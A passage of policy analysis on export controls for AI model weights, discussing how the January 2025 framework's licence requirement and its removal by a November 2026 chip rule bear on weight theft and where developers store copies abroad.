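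The block on foreign access could work only because Anthropic held the weights and ran the servers. It would not have affected a thief with a copy, who might have valued that copy more while everyone else abroad had no access.

The January 2025 framework also required an export licence for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule, which tightened the limits on chips, removed this requirement. The removal changes little for thieves, who would not apply for a licence anyway, but it may have more effect on where developers put their own copies. A licence requirement could have made developers more cautious about sending weights to data centres abroad, and each extra site is another place from which somebody could steal them.
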